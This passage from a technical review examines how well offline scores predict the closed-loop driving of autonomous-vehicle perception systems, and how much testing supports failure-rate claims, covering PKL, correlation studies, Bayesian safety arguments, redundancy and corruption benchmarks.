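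Philion and colleagues score a detector by how much its errors change a planner's predictions. Their planner is a neural network trained on recorded journeys to predict where a car will go next. It divides the area around the car into 30-centimetre squares and predicts the probability that the car will be in each one, at quarter-second intervals over the next four seconds. They run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected objects, then measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting score, called PKL, is zero for a perfect detector.

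In a simplified case with two possible futures, the planner might give the car a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of stopping. A phantom object behind the car leaves these chances unchanged and adds nothing to PKL, but one in its path might reverse them, which would add 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76.

Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. They used 75 scenes where PKL and NDS ranked the two sets differently, and 79% of the 730 answers matched PKL's ranking. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, so the result is modest support for PKL.

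PKL measures how much detection errors change the car's plan, so it depends on the car's situation as well as on the detector. Errors seldom change the plan of a stationary car. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), one detector had an mAP of 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it was barely moving, but its PKL was ten times worse when the car was barely moving.

PKL can miss a dangerous error if the plan barely changes. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a slow car that is already braking gently when a phantom object appears and makes it brake hard. Because the car was hardly moving, its path is almost the same with or without the phantom, and PKL stays low. The paper's proposed alternative compares the costs that the planner assigns to its options, and it detects the error.

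*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) and *EPSM* (2025) propose further scores that give more weight to objects the car might hit. Both warn that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

### Sixteen detectors in the same car

These measures are all plausible, but their inventors had mostly not shown that they predict how well a car drives better than mAP does. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested several of them at the University of Tübingen in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector and kept two versions of each, one after 36 hours of training and one after 72. They then ran each of the 16 in the same simulated car, with the same tracker, planner and controller. The simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the detector only had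 to find other road users.

Schreier and colleagues used each detector to drive 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They counted collisions and calculated a driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. For the planner-centred measures, they calculated the distance in metres between the path planned from the detections and the path planned from the true objects, either averaged along the path or at its end. They did not use PKL itself.

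The table shows the absolute correlation between each offline measure and the results of the drives. A value of 1 would mean that the 16 points lay exactly on a straight line, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relationship.

| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
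| Planned paths, average distance | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of direction | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Planned paths, distance at the end | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Weighting AP by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues suggest that many collisions happen when the detector misses something directly ahead, which this weighting penalises heavily. The weighting also favours detectors that make the car overcautious, which means it completes less of its route. The best offline measure therefore depends on which outcome the engineer wants to predict.

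The order of the measures is uncertain. Even if the 16 detectors were independent, an observed correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.95. Some are versions of the same detector, so the uncertainty is probably greater. AP could easily rank ahead of NDS with another set of detectors. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner, and another planner might depend on different features of the detections.

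Schreier and colleagues calculated the offline scores from recordings of the same 36 drives, which probably strengthened all the correlations. They scored each detector on situations that its own driving had produced, rather than on situations from someone else's driving, as they would have with a public dataset.

Liao and colleagues report a similar pattern in their own earlier simulations, where collision rate had a correlation of 0.70 with mAP, 0.81 with NDS and 0.93 with NDS-USC. The last result is encouraging, but the same team designed NDS-USC.

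### Ranking models and estimating failure rates

These correlations justify using offline scores to discard weak candidates. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the offline scores and three days to drive all the routes with one detector. However, they deliberately included half-trained models in their sample, and telling those from finished models is easier than choosing between two good detectors.

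A correlation does not give the failure rate of any one model. Suppose three detectors with APs of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 cause 30, 20 and 10 collisions on the same routes. The correlation between AP and collisions is −1. It would still be −1 if the detectors caused 1,030, 1,020 and 1,010 collisions, because adding the same number to each count leaves the correlation unchanged.

Engineers could use a line through the 16 points to estimate how many collisions a new detector would cause, but only with the same planner, routes, traffic and confidence threshold, which Schreier and colleagues set at 0.3 for every detector. The 36 routes also total only about 54 kilometres. That is too short to distinguish a detector good enough for a production car from many that are not, because both would probably cause no collisions over that distance. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the particular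 detector in its car, such as Salay and colleagues' calculation of how many misses a braking system can tolerate.

### When small errors add up

Offline tests did much worse in a study of steering networks. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three public networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, each in 90 simulated scenarios. A network failed a scenario in the offline test if its average steering error was 2.5 degrees or more, and in the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

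| Network | Closed-loop failures | Of these, passed offline | Failed offline only | Scenarios with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the offline test missed unsafe driving. In one scenario the network's error never reached 1 degree on any image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. A small error moves the car slightly to one side, the next image shows the road from the new position, and a further error moves the car again. The offline test misses this build-up because every image comes from a car that is still where it should be. A tumour detector does not have this problem, because its marks on one scan do not change the next scan.

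The limit of 2.5 degrees was also generous. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it because a car travelling at 30 km/h and 2.5 degrees off course drifts a metre in 2.7 seconds, their estimate of a driver's reaction time. At that speed, a 1-degree error takes about seven seconds to produce the same drift. They report that halving the limit still left many disagreements between the offline and closed-loop results. The networks also drove poorly in these scenarios, which included snow and fog. They failed at least 80% of the scenarios in closed loop, so an offline test that automatically failed every scenario would have agreed with the closed-loop result at least that often.

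Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as straight roads, in which offline testing would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that could predict with more than 71% accuracy whether offline and online results would agree.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella's *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023) replicated the conference version of this work, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), but disputed the explanation for two main reasons. First, the correct steering angles came from an autopilot that drove its own path, so they did not correspond to the images that the network saw as it went off course. Second, averaging the error over a whole scenario hides a short lapse. A network that is wrong by half a degree for 57 seconds and by 10 degrees for the next three has an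 average error of only about 1 degree.

Stocco and colleagues trained two of the networks to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of the car around a similar one. They caused failures by corrupting the camera images with effects such as fog and blur. They then measured the steering error only in the three seconds before the car left the track, using the angle from the most similar training image as the correct one. The offline and closed-loop verdicts now agreed in 94% and 100% of cases in simulation, and in 83% and 86% with the physical car. When they averaged the error over whole scenarios instead, as in the original study, the offline test again missed many of the failures.

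The replication shows that individual errors usually become large before a failure, and that averaging over a long period can hide them. It does not show that offline testing can replace closed-loop testing, because the testers knew which three seconds to examine only after the car had left the track. Errors caused by image corruption may also be more sudden than the slow drift in the original study.

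The Tübingen results are compatible with both studies. Schreier and colleagues compared driving performance with 16 detectors, averaged over 36 routes, whereas the steering studies tested whether one network would fail in one scenario. Averages can rank models correctly even if they predict individual failures badly. A planner that receives a fresh list of objects several times a second can also recover from some errors that would compound in a steering network.

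### Networks without a separate perception output

The steering networks are simple examples of end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a steering command or a planned path. If the network does not output object detections, engineers cannot calculate its recall for stop signs. They also cannot directly test a requirement like the one in the AMLAS guidance that a component identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. They have to rewrite it as a requirement on the car's behaviour, such as stopping before a crossing when someone is on it.

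Some end-to-end networks still produce object boxes as an intermediate step. Liao and colleagues retrained one of these networks, SparseDrive, to place its boxes more safely, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. Scoring such boxes can reveal a weakness, but if the planner also receives other internal signals, it may respond to a pedestrian the network hasn't boxed or fail to respond to one it has.

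The usual offline score for a planned path is its displacement error, the distance in metres from the path that a human driver took. This score penalises good paths that differ from the human's. If the human waited behind a parked lorry and the network plans to pass it safely, the error is large. A path only 30 centimetres from the human's has a small error but might hit a cyclist. A network can also score well without any information about the road. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small network could match the best displacement errors on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

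*DriveE2E* (2025) found a partial link between offline error and closed-loop driving on more varied roads. Of five end-to-end models, the one with the highest displacement error drove worst in the closed loop, but the one with the lowest error did not drive best. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that offline scores should only be auxiliary indicators, since they cannot measure accumulating errors or a network's ability to recover.

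### What eight systems can show

Wang and colleagues at Bosch examined whether a better offline score would solve the problem. They used only published results for systems that other researchers had scored both offline and in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. They compared rankings, so a correlation of 1 means that both tests put the systems in the same order.

Across seven systems, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and the closed-loop driving score, but the seven pairs of values in its table give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the conclusion that displacement error did not predict the driving score still stands.

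They then tested the PDM score from a benchmark called NAVSIM. For this score, the network plans the next four seconds, and software checks the plan against the recorded traffic. The formula is

PDM = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

The first two factors fall to zero if the car causes a crash or leaves the drivable area. A plan that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores 0.92. The same plan scores zero if the car causes a crash.

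Across eight systems, the correlation between the PDM score and the driving score was 0.90. Of the PDM score's components, progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and the collision check only 0.45. Wang and colleagues attribute the collision check's weak correlation partly to a ceiling effect, since all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

The clearest disagreement is over a system called SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but came only fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since on their account the simulator penalises slow cars. Their own data do not fit this explanation well, because SafeDrive ranked third of the eight systems for progress, ahead of two that beat it in driving. They also say the scoring protocol used for these eight systems reports slow driving separately.

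Eight systems are too few to settle such questions. With so small a sample, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, and a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with one from about −0.4 to 0.9. Several simpler formulas, including the plain sum of the road and progress scores, also gave 0.90, so these results do not show which formula is best. The systems also differed in their sensors, network designs and training data, and rerunning the same system can change its driving score by about five points.

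The closed-loop score is also a limited measure of safety, however realistic the simulator is. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian therefore gets 50 points, the same as a car that hits nobody and stops halfway. A high correlation with this score shows that an offline test can predict a mixture of progress and safety. Wang and colleagues did not compare the offline collision check with the number of closed-loop collisions, which is the comparison a safety case would need.

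## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

A good offline score can show that one detector is better than another, but a safety case must also include the chosen detector's failure rate. To support that rate, a team must count failures over many encounters that resemble real use, and a lower claimed rate requires more encounters.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a detector misses each sign with probability p, and the encounters are independent. The probability that it finds n signs in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long run without a miss would be unlikely, so such a run counts as evidence that p is low. Engineers usually set the limit at 5% and solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

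n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the results support a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. One failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to support the same bound by more than half.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
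| 1 in 100 million hours | about 300 million hours | about 474 million hours |

The last row shows the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures at ASIL D. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years to complete 300 million hours.

The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate worse than the one claimed would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the detector meets the claim. A detector that misses 1 sign in 100,000, a tenth of the failure rate claimed in the second row, still has a 26% chance of failing the test by missing at least one sign in 29,956 encounters.

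Repeating the test until the detector passes undermines the result. A detector that misses exactly 1 sign in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. If a team makes a trivial change after each failure and reports only the final pass, that pass is much weaker evidence than the claimed 95% confidence suggests.

### Why frames are not trials

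A perception system that misses a sign in one frame tends to miss it in the next. A test on 2,000 frames, with 40 frames of each of 50 signs, therefore contains far fewer than 2,000 independent trials.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per sign and ρ is the correlation between results from the same sign. With 40 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.9 = 36.1. The 2,000 frames therefore carry about as much information as 55 independent frames (2,000 / 36.1).

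If the detector misses nothing, 2,000 independent frames would support a miss rate below 0.15%, but 55 would only support a rate below 5.3%. Using the design effect to correct the number of frames is approximate here, because it describes the uncertainty of an average. Treating each of the 50 signs as one trial gives a similar limit of 5.8%.

Recording more frames of the same signs hardly helps. With 400 frames of each of 50 signs, the test has 20,000 frames but only as much information as about 55 independent ones. If the team instead records four frames of each of 500 signs, those 2,000 frames carry as much information as about 540 independent ones.

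Encounters can also be correlated, for instance when all 50 signs come from one foggy evening. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a safety monitor as a trial, rather than each camera or lidar sample, but accept that successive decisions are only approximately independent. In their calculations for an assessor who doubts independence, confidence in the monitor first rose as the run without failures grew, then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures could mean a long spell of easy conditions. Assuming independence gave the most optimistic answer in their example. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown.

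### The case against testing alone

Long before cars used neural networks, software engineers were concerned about how much testing a very low failure rate requires. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed to fail with a probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for 10^10 hours, more than a million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

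They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as testers remove bugs. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less.

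Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing. Under their model of the observer's ignorance, the program has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion more failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation.

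A development method's good record adds only limited support to a failure-rate claim. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable products in ten attempts, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that the eleventh will also be ultra-reliable is 11/12. There is still about an 8% chance that it will miss its target, by an unknown amount.

Littlewood and Strigini object that a team could meet such a target without being able to show it. They do not conclude that the target itself is unreasonable, since a rate of 10^-9 per hour gives about a 10% chance of one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises the difficulty of showing that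 such targets are met.

The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, testers would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

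Large robotaxi fleets can now collect mileage on the smaller of these scales, but only after release and over many versions of the software. A well-funded test programme can still support a more modest claim, such as a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters. An important question is therefore whether engineers can combine weaker claims about the car's parts into a strong claim about the whole car.

### Starting from prior evidence

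A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how probable the assessor considers each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Few assessors could justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they make only a limited statement about the failure rate, and the analysis uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this to RAND's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior puts that 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% on a car slightly worse than human drivers. The odds on the safer car start at 9 to 1, and testing must raise them to 19 to 1 for 95% confidence.

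Each mile without a death slightly raises the odds that the car is the safer of the two. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(n × 1.08 × 10^-8), where 1.08 × 10^-8 is the difference between the two death rates per mile. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means multiplying the odds by 19/9, which takes about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

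In the favourable case, the road test only about doubles the odds, so the result depends mainly on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. That argument is much weaker if the subsystem needs a neural network to detect pedestrians. The method also cannot support claims stricter than the goal in the prior, however far the car drives.

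A failure can greatly increase the amount of testing this approach requires. To claim fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the same assessor would need 3.9 billion miles. A standard analysis that starts by treating all death rates as equally probable would require 1.15 billion.

The amount of testing needed also depends on how much detail the failure log records. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who knew only that a safety monitor had made an error with assessors who knew whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm. After one error in about 9 × 10^11 decisions, the better-informed assessor needed about 10^13 further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as the less-informed assessor. If the assessor's prior allowed for good monitors that almost never make one kind of error, a single error of that kind could make that confidence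 impossible to regain. Leaving out the type of error therefore makes the analysis more optimistic, even though each assessor uses the most pessimistic prior available.

### Counting more frequent events

Testers can also count injuries or crashes, which happen more often than deaths. Kalra and Paddock report that human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, showing that a vehicle matches these rates takes about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

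Deaths are hard to estimate from injuries. Human drivers injure about 70 people for every one they kill, but an automated car may crash in different ways, so the ratio may not hold. If the car caused half as many injuries per mile and each injury was three times as likely to be fatal, it would kill 50% more people. Zhao and colleagues also warn against basing safety claims on a fall in the number of times test drivers take over, because a downward trend does not establish the rate of dangerous failures.

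For a detector, the more frequent event might be a short run of misses. In the stopped-car example, a crash takes at least 14 misses, so engineers might count runs of five and extrapolate to longer ones. This works if long runs are just short runs that happened to continue, but not if they have a different cause, such as a car whose paint reflects badly from every angle.

### Estimating performance by situation

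An overall average can hide poor results in fog, so Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and count successes and failures separately for each. They tested the method with a YOLO detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The table shows the results for people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
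|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The calculations use subjective logic, a form of probability that separately records how much evidence supports an estimate. The uncertainty is 2 / (n + 2), where n is the number of people in that situation, so it starts at 1 and shrinks as the data grow. The estimated recall starts at 50% with no data, which is why 5 people found out of 22 gives 25% rather than 23%.

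CUBICS then combines the results for each situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs. The overall recall is still 65.3%, but the uncertainty is 21 times greater than when all the images are pooled, because it includes the limited evidence on rare situations and doubt about how common they are. If the weather is uncertain, CUBICS divides each result between the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% probability of rain, for example, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

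Herd and colleagues classify fog at dawn or dusk as a situation where recall looks adequate but more testing is needed. However, the detector found only 5 of 22 people in those conditions. A standard 95% interval for its recall is about 8% to 45%, well below its recall in clear daylight. CUBICS treats each person as an independent trial, so the interval would be wider if the 22 people appeared in only a few images. It also gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as one directly ahead, and cannot account for situations that nobody has defined.

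Dividing the data by condition can increase or reduce the amount of testing needed. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 separately for all 1,728 combinations in the earlier stop-sign example, a team would need about 52 million encounters. But a rare situation may not need such a strict limit. If fog at dawn accounts for one encounter in 1,000, a miss rate of 1% there adds 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. The team can support that limit with 299 foggy dawn encounters without a miss. It can seek out those conditions instead of waiting for them to occur in about 299,000 ordinary encounters.

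Suppose a detector must have a recall of at least 95%, and it finds 97 of 100 signs in a test. It has passed, but if all values of recall were equally probable beforehand, there is still a 25% chance that its true recall is below 95%. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses subjective logic to model how pieces of evidence for such a requirement depend on each other, so that the safety case can include the uncertainty as well as the score.

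### Two channels and their shared failures

Redundancy can greatly reduce the amount of testing, as in Werling and colleagues' three-sensor example. Suppose a car has a camera channel and a lidar channel, and brakes if either detects a pedestrian. Each channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters, and developers can test each channel on about 30,000 encounters instead of testing the pair on 300 million.

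Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses are shared. The probability that both miss is then 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million, which is 100 times higher than if all misses were independent. Almost all of this probability comes from the shared misses, known as common-cause failures, since the independent ones add only about one in 100 million. Making each channel's other failures rarer would hardly help.

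The channels can fail together even without a common part because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. Suppose all the misses occur in heavy spray, which accounts for 1% of encounters, and each channel misses 1% of pedestrians there. Each still misses one in 10,000 overall. Even if the two channels' misses in spray are independent, both miss in 1% × 1% × 1% of encounters, which is again one in a million.

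Butler and Finelli show how easily testing can fail to reveal that two programs' failures are not independent. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so that they would fail together once in 10^10 hours if their failures were independent. If they instead fail together once in 10^7 hours, a 100-year test would still have a better than 90% chance of producing no joint failure.

The best-known measurements of joint failures come from programs rather than sensors. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that diversity brings some gain over a single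 version, but this evidence doesn't show how large the gain is for a particular pair.

A camera and a lidar measure different physical properties, so they may share fewer failures than two programs written from one specification. A team has to measure how many failures they share, using those sensors in the conditions where they will work. To show that fewer than 1% of the camera's misses are shared, the team would need to examine 299 of them and find that the lidar detected the pedestrian every time. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000, collecting 299 misses takes about three million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly for a joint miss rate of one in a million. Testing in spray, fog and low sun produces misses faster, but the team then has to know how common those conditions are.

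### What generalisation bounds promise

Learning theory offers a different kind of guarantee, called a generalisation bound, which uses the training data instead of a separate test. EASA asks applicants to provide such bounds. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined them in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, using a network for visual landing guidance as an example.

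One of the simplest bounds applies to any training method that chooses from a finite set of H possible models. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of independent training examples. The term ln H is the price of choosing the model after seeing the data, since a large enough set will contain some models that fit the examples by luck.

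A neural network with 10 million 32-bit weights has 2^320,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 222 million. With the 52,000 images from the stop-sign example, the last term is 46, which means that the error rate on new images is at most 4,600 percentage points above the training error. This bound is correct but useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the term to five percentage points would take about 44 billion independent images.

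More refined bounds account for how far a trained network can be compressed, or how little its weights moved during training. Some give meaningful limits for large networks, but usually far above 1 in 10,000. A separate test set gives a much tighter bound because the model is fixed before testing, so H is 1. With 52,000 independent test images and 95% confidence, the last term falls to about half a percentage point, and a test with no errors supports a failure rate below 0.006%. Neither method covers images from conditions that differ from those in the data.

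### After retraining or a change of roads

All these calculations apply to one model in one set of conditions. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the environment. Test results from before a detector was retrained cannot show whether retraining made it worse at something other than what it was meant to improve.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence survives. Suppose the first version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The amount of driving that the second version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the first:

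| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

In the last row, the second version needs more than twice as many miles as the first did, because 90% prior confidence that the first met its design goal has been replaced by a weaker belief that the second is probably no worse than the first. More failure-free miles with the old version can even weaken the case for the new one, because they may be evidence that the old version was exceptionally safe rather than that both versions are safe.

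The same calculation applies when a car moves to another city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the approach to a car that stays in one place as the seasons change. Evidence from autumn and winter may not represent spring and summer, so the assessor must justify the belief that the new season is no more dangerous per scenario than the old one.

A team can test a new version of a detector on old recordings, which it can't do with a complete car. If the retrained model also finds every sign in 29,956 recorded encounters, the original bound applies to it, provided that nobody used those recordings to train it or to choose between versions. That condition becomes harder to meet with each release, since developers learn which changes pass the test. If the car moves to a country with different signs, the team has to record new encounters.

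## Tests on degraded and unfamiliar inputs, and the monitors meant to catch them

Recorded data contain few examples of the conditions that worry safety engineers most. In the 10,000 driving images that Herd and colleagues divided by situation, only 22 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Test teams therefore produce difficult inputs themselves by degrading existing recordings, searching for images that defeat the detector, or altering real signs. The detector has to cope with such inputs inside the operational design domain, but for those outside it the system needs a runtime monitor, a separate check that flags inputs or outputs the system should not trust.

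### Building hard tests and setting a pass mark

| Test | What the tester does | How the tester knows the right answer | Typical pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded corruption | Adds fog, noise or sensor loss in steps | The original labels still apply | Recall stays above a limit up to a stated severity |
| Metamorphic test | Makes a change with a known effect | The original output predicts the new one | The new output matches the prediction within a tolerance |
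| Search | Looks for inputs that cause errors | A rule, a label or a second model | No error in a set number of attempts |
| Physical tampering | Alters a real sign | The tester put the sign there | The car still recognises the sign in time |

A severity scale is useful only if the team can relate it to the operational design domain. If the domain covers visibility down to 150 metres, the detector should meet its recall requirement at 300 and at 150 metres. The team would then test whether the monitor raises an alarm at 50 metres, which is outside the domain.

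Metamorphic tests need no labels, so a team can run them on millions of frames. Brightening an image slightly should not make a pedestrian disappear, and shifting it 20 pixels to the right should move every bounding box the same distance. The tester has to choose changes carefully, because mirroring a "turn left" sign makes it mean "turn right". Since these tests only measure consistency, a detector that misses the same pedestrian before and after the change still passes.

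Search methods are designed to find failures faster than random testing. *DeepXplore* (2017) runs several networks on the same task and adjusts an image until they disagree, so at least one of them must be wrong. It cannot find a mistake that all of them share. *TensorFuzz* (2018) uses fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which a program repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that trigger new behaviour. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method for driving networks that combines the two ideas, using a search to choose among image transformations.

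A search for failures is designed to pick inputs likely to cause them, so the number it finds is not a failure rate. If it finds none, the detector may be good or the search may be poor. A team can test the search by planting a known weakness in the detector and checking whether the search finds it.

### Corruption benchmarks for 3D detectors

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced what became a standard test of this kind. They defined 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data, each at five severities, applied them to the validation sets of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, and scored 24 trained detectors. The main results are the average score over all corruptions and severities, and the percentage by which that average falls below the score on clean data.

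The table gives mAP on nuScenes for three of the detectors. Each row averages the five severities.

| Condition | BEVFusion (camera and lidar) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (camera) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 68.5 | 59.3 | 41.7 |
| Snow | 62.8 | 55.9 | 5.7 |
| Fog | 54.1 | 43.8 | 32.8 |
| Fast-moving objects | 51.6 | 44.3 | 20.2 |
| Lidar loses part of its view | 27.2 | 20.8 | – |
| Error in correcting lidar data for the car's own motion | 27.6 | 11.0 | – |
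| Average over all applicable corruptions | 61.0 | 49.8 | 22.8 |

BEVFusion loses only 11% on average, but about 60% in two of the conditions.

The effect of a corruption also depends on the dataset. Simulated snow lowered every detector's score by more than 35% on KITTI but lowered CenterPoint's by only 6% on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to bad weather in the nuScenes training data. That is plausible, but they also used different simulators to add snow to the two datasets' lidar data, so the snow may have been milder on nuScenes.

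Simulated weather seems to be a reasonable guide to which detectors are more robust. Dong and colleagues found that scores in simulated weather were consistent with scores in real bad weather, and *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) had earlier reported that gains on synthetic corruptions accompanied gains in real rain, snow and fog. Neither result means that a detector's miss rate in simulated fog predicts the same miss rate in real fog.

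In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added combined failures of camera and lidar. They tested six detectors that use both sensors on 16 types of corruption at three severities. For several corruptions, the severities were set in physical units. Fog, for example, reduced visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres. The detectors kept between 55% and 67% of the nuScenes Detection Score they achieved on clean data. Losing images from up to five cameras had little effect alone, as did incomplete lidar readings, but the two together caused a large drop. In fog, scores held steady at 300 and 150 metres and fell sharply at 50 metres, so a test that stopped at 150 metres would have missed the drop.

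BEVFusion kept 89% of its score in the 2023 benchmark but only 55% in this one. The two benchmarks use different scores, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of corruptions. A claim that a detector "retains 89% under corruption" therefore means little without a list of the corruptions tested.

The two teams also seem to disagree about whether accurate detectors are more robust. Dong and colleagues found that detectors with higher clean scores usually had higher corrupted scores too. Liu and colleagues found no strong link, but they measured the share of its clean score that each detector kept, and their six detectors had similar clean scores, between 69 and 74. The detector with the highest clean score kept 62%, while CMT, which ranked third, kept 67%. Clean accuracy is therefore a fair basis for rejecting poor detectors, but it doesn't help much in choosing between good ones.

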